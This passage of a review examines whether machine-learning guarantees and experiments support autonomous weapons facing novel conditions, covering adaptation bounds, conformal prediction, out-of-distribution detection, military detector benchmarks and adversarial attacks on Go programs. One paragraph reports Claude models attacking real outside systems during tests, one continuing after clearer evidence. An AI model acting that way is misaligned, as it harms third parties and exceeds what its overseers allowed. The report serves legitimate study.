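Here h is the trained model, ε_S(h) is its error on the source S, and ε_T(h) is its error on the target T. The distance d(S, T) is based on how often two models of the same kind disagree. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of source scenes and some fraction of target scenes, and the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs is ½ d(S, T). Measuring this needs no labels, because we can count disagreements without knowing which model is right. The term λ is the error of the best joint model, which is the model with the lowest sum of source and target error.

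In the scene example, the source error is 3.8 percent and the share of cluttered scenes rises by 60 points. If the model class contains two models that agree on every open scene and disagree on every cluttered one, ½ d(S, T) equals that rise, and the bound is 63.8 percent plus λ. The bound holds, but it is so far above the actual error of 14.6 percent that it is nearly useless as a forecast.

The bound is more useful for explaining failures, because λ reflects a problem that comparing appearances can't reveal. It is large when no single model does well on both source and target. Imagine that covered pickup trucks carry vegetables where the training pictures were taken and rocket launchers in the war zone. A model that sees only the outside of a truck can't be right in both places. Many adaptation methods reduce the distance between source and target by training a model to ignore visible differences,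 but that won't help with the pickups. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that bringing the samples closer together may not be enough if no model does well on both. If λ is too large, a model trained on the source can never be approximately correct on the target, according to *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018).

Calculating λ requires correct labels from the war zone, which the engineers lack. They could in principle estimate the distance from unlabelled pictures from both places, but Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the calculation can take exponential time, even for models that just draw a flat boundary between two classes.

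### Preparing for the worst of a chosen set

Distributionally robust optimisation doesn't require engineers to know the target distribution. They choose a set U of distributions that they want the model to withstand, and then look for the model whose worst result within that set is best:

choose h to minimise the largest value of error_Q(h) over all Q in U

Here error_Q(h) is the error of model h when scenes follow the distribution Q. Suppose U contains every mix with between 10 and 70 percent cluttered scenes. The recogniser described above has a worst-case error of 14.6 percent. A second recogniser errs on 5 percent of open scenes and 10 percent of cluttered ones, so its worst-case error is 8.5 percent. The second is the robust choice, although its error at the original 90/10 mix is 5.5 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the first. An army might well accept 1.7 extra percentage points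 of error in easy conditions to get the lower worst-case error, and it can make this choice without estimating how likely any mix is.

This answers some of Reid's objection, because the mixes in U have no probabilities attached. But somebody has to decide which mixes U includes. One common method is to include every distribution within a fixed distance ρ of a nominal one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a related method has to fix a cautious setting in advance because it receives no data for estimating the size of the shift. Under several popular distance measures, a distribution is infinitely far from the nominal one if it includes an event to which the nominal one gives zero probability. U then excludes any distribution that includes a wholly new kind of scene, however large ρ is.

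*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing autonomous systems against the worst distribution in such a set, and says this makes "unmodeled risks part of the design". That claim is too strong, because the test covers only the worst case within a set that people specified, and an enemy gains by acting outside it. The paper also calls for continuous monitoring and a fallback, which would hardly be necessary if the set contained everything.

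### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent: each ace dealt makes the next card less likely to be an ace.

The method turns a model's single answer into a set of answers. Engineers choose a score for how badly a label fits a picture and calculate it for the correct labels of n calibration pictures that they kept out of training. They then set a cut-off so that a share 1 − α of those scores fall at or below it. For a new picture, the set contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the new picture is exchangeable with the calibration pictures, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any rank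 among theirs, so

P(true label is in the set) = ⌈n(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration pictures and an α of 10 percent, the probability is exactly 90 percent. This probability does not depend on how good the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets such as "tank, lorry or bus".

A designer could let a drone attack only if the set contains "tank" and nothing else. The 90 percent is an average over all scenes, so if 90 percent of scenes are open and 10 percent are cluttered, the true label could be in the set for every open scene and for no cluttered one. Fewer than 90 percent of attacks might hit tanks, because the drone attacks only some of the objects and may be wrong more often about those.

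Exchangeability fails once the enemy changes what the drone sees. If only the mix of scenes has changed, and engineers know the new mix, they can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration pictures. If the mix shifts from 90% open and 10% cluttered to 30% open and 70% cluttered, each cluttered picture counts seven times and each open one counts a third of a time. Reweighting doesn't work for a new kind of scene, because the calibration set has no pictures of it.

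Gibbs and Candès proposed a version for data whose distribution changes in unknown ways. It adjusts the setting α_t after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the miss rate that the engineers want, err_t is 1 if the true label was outside the set at step t and 0 if it was inside, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next set larger. They proved that, for any sequence of data whatsoever,

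|average miss rate over T steps − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the paper's values of 0.005 for γ and 0.1 for both α and α₁, the right-hand side is 181/T. The miss rate is therefore guaranteed only to be within 18 percentage points of 10 percent after 1,000 steps, but within 1.8 points after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, including that of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, Reid's main example of statistical methods failing. During the crisis, a version with a fixed setting missed far too often, but the adaptive version's miss rate, averaged over two-year windows, stayed close to the target. So a statistical method can keep working through an event of this kind without foreseeing it, in this case by widening its ranges after misses.

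*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), which credits Gibbs and Candès with the approach, describes the result as a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A method could meet the 90 percent target exactly by listing every possible label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time. The update also uses the true answer after each step. In stock forecasting, the exchange publishes that answer every day, but after a strike, nobody may ever find out what the target actually was.

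### Learning without a distribution

In online learning, there is no distribution at all. An agent chooses an action in each round, then learns how much it lost, and the losses may come from an enemy who has studied the agent's method. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's Hedge algorithm (1997) is a standard example. It starts with N strategies of equal weight. In each round it picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and afterwards multiplies every strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where each loss is between 0 and 1 and η controls the speed of learning. With a suitable η, Hedge has the following guarantee over T rounds:

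expected loss of Hedge − loss of the best single strategy ≤ √( (T/2) ln N )

For 10 strategies and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.14, so a full loss cuts a strategy's weight by about 13 percent. The right-hand side is √(500 × 2.303), or about 34. Hedge's expected number of losses is at most about 34 higher than that of the best strategy in hindsight, or 3.4 percent of the rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 339, or 0.34 percent.

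Suppose the drone operators in the previous section's convoy example use Hedge with two strategies, "north road" and "south road", and find out each morning which road the convoy took. Over 1,000 nights, the convoy must have taken one of the roads at least 500 times. The bound for two strategies is about 19, so the operators can expect to catch the convoy at least 481 times. This holds without assigning any probability to the commander's behaviour, even if the commander has a copy of the program and knows everything except the random picks.

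Some learning methods work without a stationary process, a complete list of the enemy's tactics or a prior, which answers part of Reid's objection. The only randomness involved comes from the agent itself.

The guarantee still doesn't protect a weapon. It only limits Hedge's losses relative to those of the best strategy in the set. If the best of the ten strategies loses 600 times in 1,000 rounds, Hedge may lose about 634 times and satisfy the bound. Hedge also can't add a third strategy once the convoy takes its forest track. The comparison uses the losses that actually occurred, but an enemy might have acted differently if the agent had stuck to one strategy throughout.

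The standard version of Hedge also requires feedback on the loss of every strategy in every round, including the nine that the agent didn't pick. Other versions need less feedback but have looser guarantees, and they still need some. A drone that dives into its target destroys its own camera, and smoke or a lost link may prevent anyone else from seeing the result.

The bound also assumes a limit on how much harm a single round can do. If one error can do 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 34 becomes the equivalent of about 34,000 ordinary errors. An average over many rounds is the wrong measure for an error that nobody can undo.

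### When one mistake is final

Most guarantees in online learning assume that an agent can recover from every mistake, because it learns by trying things. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, name autonomous weapons among the systems that nobody would want to learn this way. Instead of adding up losses, they multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round:

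overall chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened so far. The agent never observes these chances, but it can ask a mentor, who shows it the right action for the current situation.

The paper's negative result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows, even if the mentor would never have caused one. The proof uses a case in which the possible situations are divided into many sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each. Advice about one section therefore reveals nothing about the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent mostly has to guess, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess may be only slightly dangerous,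 but the risk adds up. If each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one through 500 wrong guesses is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent.

Plaut and colleagues also give conditions under which asking for help works. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a class that is simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over between similar situations:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

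In this formula, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L limits how much more dangerous it can be to use the mentor's action from x′ in x. Their algorithm follows a modified version of Hedge in familiar situations and asks for help when the situation is far from any that the mentor has dealt with. As the number of rounds grows, both the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses the same idea where actions can change the environment permanently. The 2025 paper handles such changes by keeping the total irreversible damage small.

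The agent may become independent very slowly. With n features describing a situation, the upper bound on the share of rounds in which it asks a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. For ten features, halving the bound takes about four trillion times as many rounds. The true share may fall much faster, but the bound alone doesn't justify promising an army a self-sufficient weapon.

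An enemy can also undermine the condition that similar situations call for similar actions. The tractor with a sheet-metal shell and a stove inside produces nearly the same sensor readings as a tank, but the right action is the opposite. L would have to be so large that the guarantee would be worthless. Jamming can also cut off the mentor.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All of these methods would be safer if the weapon could detect when its assumptions had failed. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a machine can learn to do this. They extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

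The detector trains only on familiar inputs, but in use an unknown share of its inputs comes from another distribution. Detection counts as learnable here if a single training method can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the number of training examples grows, whichever of the permitted distributions the unfamiliar inputs come from.

If every distribution is permitted, learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible for any useful detector. Suppose an inflatable decoy and a real tank look identical from above. The best label for that picture depends on how common decoys are, which can't be learned from training pictures that contain none. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be impossible even if no picture could be both familiar and unfamiliar. A finite VC dimension, which normally makes ordinary classification learnable, isn't enough here. A finite collection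 of examples always leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be either something new or a familiar kind that the examples happened to miss.

Fang and colleagues found cases where detection is learnable, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but even for pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, the number of possible pictures has more than 3,000 digits. The detector would also need to be flexible enough to represent almost every way of dividing these pictures into two groups. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

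The difficulty is older than modern neural networks. Detection resembles learning a category from positive examples alone, and *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) quotes Natarajan's 1987 remark that, under arbitrary distributions, any such learner can be made to err with probability close to one.

Garov and Chaudhuri disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues by showing that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and engineers may collect as many examples as each case turns out to need. Detection becomes possible if the two kinds of input are always more than a distance τ apart. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and refuse the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will refuse fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of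 known size, engineers can fix the number of examples beforehand. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data have convenient properties of this kind.

In war, the gap is partly up to the enemy, whose camouflage and decoys exist to close it.

Many practical detectors have a further weakness, because they reuse a classifier that engineers trained for something else. They treat an input as unfamiliar if the classifier is unsure of the label or if the features it computes for the input are far from those of the training pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither of these measures unfamiliarity. A classifier trained to separate cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a truck from a dog, and may confidently label the dog a truck. They trained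 a separate program on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage no real detector has, and it still couldn't fully separate them on the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible. A more flexible program might do better, since this one could only draw flat boundaries, but their main argument would still hold, because no program can recover information from the features that the classifier left out of them.

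Relying on a single score causes a similar loss. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, if different inputs can share a score, different distributions of inputs can produce exactly the same pattern of scores. A detector that records only total heat can't distinguish a column of tanks from tractors heated to match, however many it observes. Measuring more things makes a disguise harder, but a limited set of measurements will still leave something out.

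### Permission to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues obtained a much stronger guarantee by changing the task. Their classifier may refuse to label an input, and it sees a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting before deciding which to refuse. An army might have such a batch, since reconnaissance drones film the front whether or not anyone labels the footage. For any training distribution P and any new distribution Q, with high probability,

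share of P refused + share of Q accepted and mislabelled ≤ ε

The method trains one model, then searches for others that label the training pictures the same way but label many of the new ones differently. It does not label the new pictures on which the models differ. Suppose one model recognises tanks by outline and another by heat. Both fit the training pictures, but they label a tank under netting differently, so the method leaves it unlabelled.

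This works even if an enemy picks the new inputs with full knowledge of the trained model. It needs both the refusals and the batch. Without refusals, an enemy who finds one mistake can repeat it.

With n training examples and n new ones, ε is roughly √(d/n) instead of d/n, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this larger value is unavoidable. If d is 100 and n is 10,000, ε is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee also limits refusals only for familiar inputs, so the classifier may refuse everything in a setting that has nothing in common with the training data. Finally, the guarantee requires the correct label for a given picture to stay the same, so the method offers no protection against misclassifying the pickup trucks that now carry rockets.

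*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows what happens when no model is perfect. If the classifier may refuse a share η of familiar inputs, its error on the new inputs it accepts is at most about

(λ + training error) / η

This is the same λ as in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. With a training error of 3.8 percent and an η of 10 percent, the limit is 38 percent even if λ is zero.

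A commander could also withdraw a model from an entire front if conditions there look too different from those in training. Klivans and colleagues proved that, with no assumption about the training distribution, this decision is as hard as judging each object separately, up to a modest amount of extra computing. A program that can distinguish the training inputs from the new inputs as whole collections can also guess slightly better than chance which collection a single input came from, and they showed how to improve that accuracy. Even with flat boundaries, an efficient method for either task would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The difficulty disappears for flat boundaries if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before deployment. This gives some support for having experts label deliberately awkward cases, though real detectors are far more complicated.

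A weapon also has to make decisions in sequence. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, train a program to imitate an expert and to stop when it can't infer from its examples what the expert would do. The program runs one policy alongside a few others that fit the training data equally well, and stops the first time any of them would act differently. The guarantee holds however much the environment's behaviour changes. But the method uses recordings of the expert operating in the new environment, so somebody must already have handled the new conditions well. Goel and colleagues also don't count any harm that occurs after the program stops. That is reasonable for a car that can pull over in a blizzard, but not for a ship's missile defence, which can't safely stop during an attack.

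Some detectors keep learning from the unlabelled inputs they receive. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) describes the danger that such a detector stores inputs it wrongly judged unfamiliar and then uses them to judge later ones. Each wrong entry makes further wrong entries more likely, and above a critical rate the errors take over the store. Checking new entries only against a fixed reference collection prevents this.

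It doesn't remove a more basic limit, which Balachandran also proved. Suppose 10 in every 100 familiar scenes look odd, and one week the number of odd scenes rises to 28. The weather may have changed, in which case all 100 scenes are still familiar. Or the enemy may have introduced 20 decoys that look just like the odd familiar scenes, leaving 80 familiar scenes, of which 8 are odd. The pictures are the same in both cases. If the detector may raise a false alarm on at most 10 percent of familiar scenes, it can flag only 10 of the 28, because all of them might be harmless. It will then catch at most 36 percent of the decoys on average. The general limit is

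largest share of unfamiliar inputs caught = α / (π + α(1 − π))

where α is the permitted false alarm rate and π is the share of unfamiliar inputs. More pictures of the same kind won't raise this limit. Somebody has to find out what a few of the odd-looking objects really were.

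## Experiments with changed data, new situations and clever opponents

Learning theory can show that some guarantees about a detector are impossible, but it doesn't predict how much worse the detector will perform in snow or when targets are under netting, so researchers have to measure this. Some test a finished model on data from somewhere new. Others change the rules of a task while a program is carrying it out, or train an opponent to find the program's weaknesses. The tests on new data come closest to a weapon's task, because they now include tanks, infrared cameras and camouflage. But they reveal the least about how a system handles surprises, because the experimenters know in advance what will change.

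### New hospitals, cameras and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten collections of real data in which conditions differ between training and testing. In one, a model learns to recognise tumours on tissue slides from several hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In a second, it has to name the species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at locations that were not in its training data. In a third, it has to identify land use in satellite pictures from later years than those it trained on, and it is scored on its accuracy in the region where it does worst.

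The standard models of the time did much worse in the new conditions. Accuracy on tumours fell from 93.2 to 70.3 percent, and the satellite score fell from 48.6 to 32.3 percent. The wildlife score dropped from 47.0 to 31.0 out of 100. (That score, called macro F1, counts both missed animals and false identifications, and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.)

A lower score in a new place may only mean that the new place is harder. In another of the ten collections, models have to find ears of wheat in photographs, and in some regions the ears grow so close together that any model would do poorly. Koh and colleagues checked for this where they could, though not in the tumour comparison, by training a second model on a mixture of old and new data and testing both models on the new data. The 48.6 percent for satellite pictures is the second model's score, so the fall to 32.3 percent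 mostly reflects what the first model's training data lacked.

Koh and colleagues also chose only collections with a large drop in performance, and left out several with little or no drop, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places. Their results therefore show that ordinary changes can seriously reduce performance, but not how often they do.

In the satellite pictures, the differences between regions appeared only when the pictures also came from later years. An army that tested a drone in a new region, and separately in a new season, could therefore miss a failure that occurs only when both change.

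The benchmark also tested distributionally robust optimisation, the method from the previous section that trains a model for the worst case in a chosen set. It clearly helped on only one of the ten collections, in which the model had to recognise abusive comments that mention different groups of people. Accuracy on the group the model handled worst rose from 56 to 70 percent, and all of those groups had appeared in the training data. On the wildlife photographs, where the test cameras were deliberately outside the set, the method lowered the score from 31.0 to 23.9.

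Much of the progress since then has come from starting with a large pretrained model. *Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026) used CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. Ordinary further training on the wildlife photographs gave a score of 35.2 at new cameras. The paper's method also adjusts the model to each new camera using a few unlabelled photographs from it, which raised the score to 39.2. Four photographs per camera worked nearly as well as sixteen. On the satellite pictures, the method reached 46.5 percent in the worst region.

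These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2020, because the older models received no pictures from the new locations. The satellite score is now close to the 48.6 percent that a 2020 model reached with training data from the new conditions. A modern model would presumably also do better with such data, so a gap may well remain. Pretraining alone isn't enough either. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP scores poorly on both tasks without training on examples of them.

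This kind of adjustment is a realistic remedy because a drone could collect a few unlabelled pictures when it arrives in a new area. But an enemy could influence the adjustment by controlling what the drone photographs first.

Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of change. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes one of them, EarthShift, which compares satellite data sets that differ in region, sensor, date or source. Sensor changes are particularly relevant to weapons, which often rely on infrared or radar.

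### Tanks, snow and infrared

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of European research institutes and arms companies, tested whether an army could simply use a public detector. The researchers ran eight families of detector, all trained on everyday pictures, on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles from military sites in France and Norway. The footage includes T-72 tanks, snow, rain and trees that partly hide the targets. It isn't public, so none of the detectors can have been trained on it.

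The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 on average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and falls as it reports objects that aren't there. A detector draws a box around each object it reports. Here a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

Larger models did better than smaller ones. Further training on drone pictures of Chinese cities improved results on footage from the air but worsened them on footage from the ground. One detector's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial footage and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground footage. No model reached 10 on a stricter version of the score for small objects seen from the air.

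Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military pictures is "still crucial". That is plausible, but they didn't train a model on such pictures for comparison, so some of the low scores may come from difficult footage. Some errors were harmless, since a model could find a tank but lose credit because its box left out the gun barrel. And because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, the experiment can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of snow.

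In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on infrared pictures from three collections of drone footage. Its score, averaged over several levels of required overlap between predicted and actual vehicle positions, was 63.3 on new pictures from the same three collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar view, and 25.6 on a fifth, which drones had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Most of the training pictures came from 80 metres or higher.

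When Eker and colleagues added real infrared pictures from the new settings to the training data, the last two scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3, so most of the loss came from gaps in the training data rather than harder pictures. The detector was built on DINOv2, a large model pretrained on a broad range of images, but its score still fell by 60 percent after a large enough change in viewpoint.

Armies may have ordinary colour pictures of a place long before they have infrared ones. Eker and colleagues therefore used image generators to turn labelled colour pictures from the new settings into artificial infrared pictures. For the low-altitude footage, converting the colour pictures to greyscale raised the detector's score from 25.6 to 33.7. Adding generated pictures to the greyscale ones raised it to as much as 41.6, a gain about 60 percent as large as the one from real infrared pictures. One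 generator made the detector worse because it moved vehicles slightly, so the labels no longer matched.

Some changes do less damage. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors for landmines on the surface and found that all of them lost accuracy on data from changed conditions, but the most robust one's score fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. On a stricter measure, its score barely fell, from 63.1 to 62.3. A detector's design and what it had learned seemed to matter more than its size alone.

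Radar is further behind. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025), Nathan Inkawhich of the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory adapted DINOv2 to radar images. The result outperformed earlier pretrained models of this kind, but he concluded that "we still have a long way to go".

Overall, large pretrained models have made detectors easier to adapt and somewhat more robust. Detector performance still drops most with small objects, large changes of viewpoint, and sensors with few public images to train on. A small drone searching for vehicles at night could face all three problems at once.

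### Looking for weak spots in advance

If missing training data causes most of the loss, engineers can look for the gaps before an enemy does. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 5,453 aerial pictures that varied in scene type, season and weather. They then used these pictures to test nine vehicle detectors, which came from training each of three designs separately on three collections of real pictures. Urban scenes gave below-average results for all nine detectors, and industrial scenes for seven.

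Panev and colleagues then added about 2,000 real pictures of each weak type of scene to training collections of 28,000 to 147,000 pictures. Eight of the nine detectors improved clearly, the best by 13 points. When they added the same number of random pictures to one of the collections, two of the three designs got worse on most types of scene. A small amount of well-chosen data can therefore help more than a large amount of arbitrary data. But they measured the gains on generated pictures, which may be easier or harder than real ones.

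Vehicle detectors trained on aerial pictures of one region work less well in other regions. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) improved the detectors' scores by 4 to 23 percent using artificial pictures of the new region. People still had to collect real pictures of that region and mark which ones contained a vehicle.

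Camouflage is a harder test because people design it to defeat detection. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) began with only 360 training pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They used image generators to add artificial branches, netting or multi-spectral covers (which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor), trained a detector on the results, and tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles.

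The artificial camouflage raised the detector's score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by only 4.4 for multi-spectral covers, and that smaller gain required extra training of the generator on real examples. Stein and colleagues point out that multi-spectral camouflage is rare in the pictures that generators learn from. The method helped least with the least familiar camouflage, so it may help little with types that nobody has photographed yet.

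The test pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling one type of vehicle from another. These gains may not carry over to the different problem of finding a netted tank among trees from a drone 100 metres up.

All of these remedies require someone to anticipate a condition, such as urban scenes, low flight or netting, and then collect or generate pictures of it. They suit known threats whose frequency is unknown, such as the inflatable decoys mentioned earlier. They help against an unanticipated threat only if it resembles one that was anticipated.

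Most of these experiments also compare only two or three conditions. They show how far a score fell between conditions, but not whether it fell gradually or suddenly, so they can't settle Reid's claim about sudden failure.

### Changing the rules of Monopoly

In the experiments described so far, the pictures changed but the task stayed the same. DARPA, the research agency of the U.S. Department of Defense, set up a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to study computer programs whose task changes. DARPA cited military use as a reason in its 2019 call for proposals, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). The programme defined novelty as anything that violates a stated or unstated assumption in a computer program's model of the world.

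*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) describes how some teams created the novelties and others built the programs that had to cope with them. The novelties fell into eight categories: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. In a driving task, for instance, a new object could be an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, and a new goal could be another driver's intent to cause a crash. The teams also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard to detect and handle.

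In one of the tests, an independent evaluator had each program play 100 games of the board game Monopoly in a row against three simple opponents. During one game the evaluator changed something, and the change lasted for the rest of the series. The evaluator scored how well the program detected the change and how often it won.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) tested a program that won 76 percent of its games when nothing changed. When something did change, it won between 29 and 94 percent, depending on the type and difficulty of the change. Four equally good players would each win 25 percent, so the worst change removed nearly all of the program's advantage. Its detection score ranged from 32 to 90 percent.

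Detecting a change and coping with it were separate abilities. On the change that reduced its performance most, the program had a detection score of 48 percent, twice that of the best competitor, but it won only 29 percent of its games while the best competitor won 43 percent. On some other changes, its detection score was only 32 percent, yet it won slightly more often than in the unchanged game, presumably because those changes made the game easier or hardly affected its strategy. A weapon may therefore recognise an unfamiliar situation and still handle it badly, or carry on successfully without having noticed the change.

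Other researchers have reused the eight categories. *NovPhy* (2023) used them to design physical-reasoning puzzles that show which kinds of novelty a program fails on. Researchers at U.S. Navy laboratories began matching possible military surprises to the same categories so that they could test SAIL-ON's programs in more realistic military settings. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for those tests but doesn't report results.

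The Monopoly program is old, so its scores are weak evidence about current AI. But unfamiliar tasks can still be hard for newer systems. Kamakshidasan and colleagues also tested their 2026 method on a simulated robot arm, using tasks that were not in its training. After one visual demonstration, the arm succeeded in 17.9 percent of attempts on one set of tasks, compared with 4.2 percent for a more conventional version.

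### A surprise that somebody wrote

For a program, a novelty written by an experimenter can be much the same as one that nobody foresaw. A student who has never seen an exam question has to work it out, even though the examiner knows the answer. SAIL-ON reproduced this situation reasonably well by having separate teams write the novelties and build the programs.

In the Monopoly experiments, every change had to be something the game's software could represent, and it had to leave the game playable. The change then stayed in place for the remaining games, so a program had dozens of chances to adapt, and losing a game did no lasting harm. The builders also knew that a change would come, though not which one. In war, several changes may come at once, and the enemy can reverse them as soon as the other side adapts.

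A success rate on novelties written for an experiment is also an average over a distribution, which the experimenters chose. Applying that rate to a war assumes that the war's surprises will resemble theirs. Failing such a test is therefore stronger evidence about how a system will perform in war than passing it. A drone that can't handle a simple rule change in a simulator is unlikely to handle a complicated one at the front, but even if it handles every change in the test, it may still fail on one that the experimenters didn't include.

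Accidents sometimes create test conditions that nobody planned. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic described four tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. They tended to discount or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, although one eventually realised its mistake and stopped. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had both mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. The model that worried Anthropic most continued its attack even when researchers made the evidence clearer, and stopped only when it was unmistakable, so failure to recognise reality wasn't the only problem.

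### Beating KataGo with bad Go

An opponent can search for a program's weaknesses instead of waiting for it to fail by accident. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

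The attacker won by luring KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well. In its most famous trick, the attacker lets KataGo build a closed loop of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the loop from outside. A competent human would see the danger and could save the loop in time, but KataGo keeps rating its position as almost certainly winning until the loop can no longer be saved.

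The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts also learned to use it without a computer's help and could then beat such programs consistently.

KataGo's training explains much of this. KataGo practiced against versions of itself, and nothing pushed either side toward such strange play, so large rings in danger hardly ever came up. Even very bad errors in those positions therefore added almost nothing to its average error. KataGo also searches ahead before each move, but a neural network guides which moves it examines. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search may not examine the moves that would save it closely enough.

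The attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it had the same advantage as the convoy commander who had a copy of the drone operators' program.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's underlying weakness persisted even in versions that had trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three more thorough defences. KataGo's developers had already built one by training the program on positions that people had set up by hand. The researchers built the other two, one by running repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and the other by replacing KataGo's type of network with a different one. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against each defended program, each attacker won more than three-quarters of its games, and most of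 the effective new attacks were variations on the ring.

Go has almost none of the features that Reid blames for failure in war. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every possible position follows from rules that the program knows. KataGo still failed, because there are far too many positions to train on and its opponent could steer the game towards ones that the training had neglected. So a learned system can work very well for years and then fail suddenly, as Reid predicts, even when there is no fundamental uncertainty about what can happen. Gaps in the training data are enough if an opponent looks for them. In war, the rules and the list of possible events are also incomplete, so an opponent has more gaps to find.

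An autonomous weapon would usually be harder to attack than KataGo, because KataGo's attacker could play unlimited games against a copy of the program. An army rarely has the enemy's software, and it may lose a vehicle each time it tests an attack on a real drone. But it may capture a drone intact, and the Go attack also worked on programs that the attacker had never trained against.

Unlike KataGo, a drone can break off when a situation looks wrong, but this would help only if it detected the danger in time. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed high until the ring of stones was lost, so a rule to stop when the estimate dropped would have taken effect too late.

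## What military trials show

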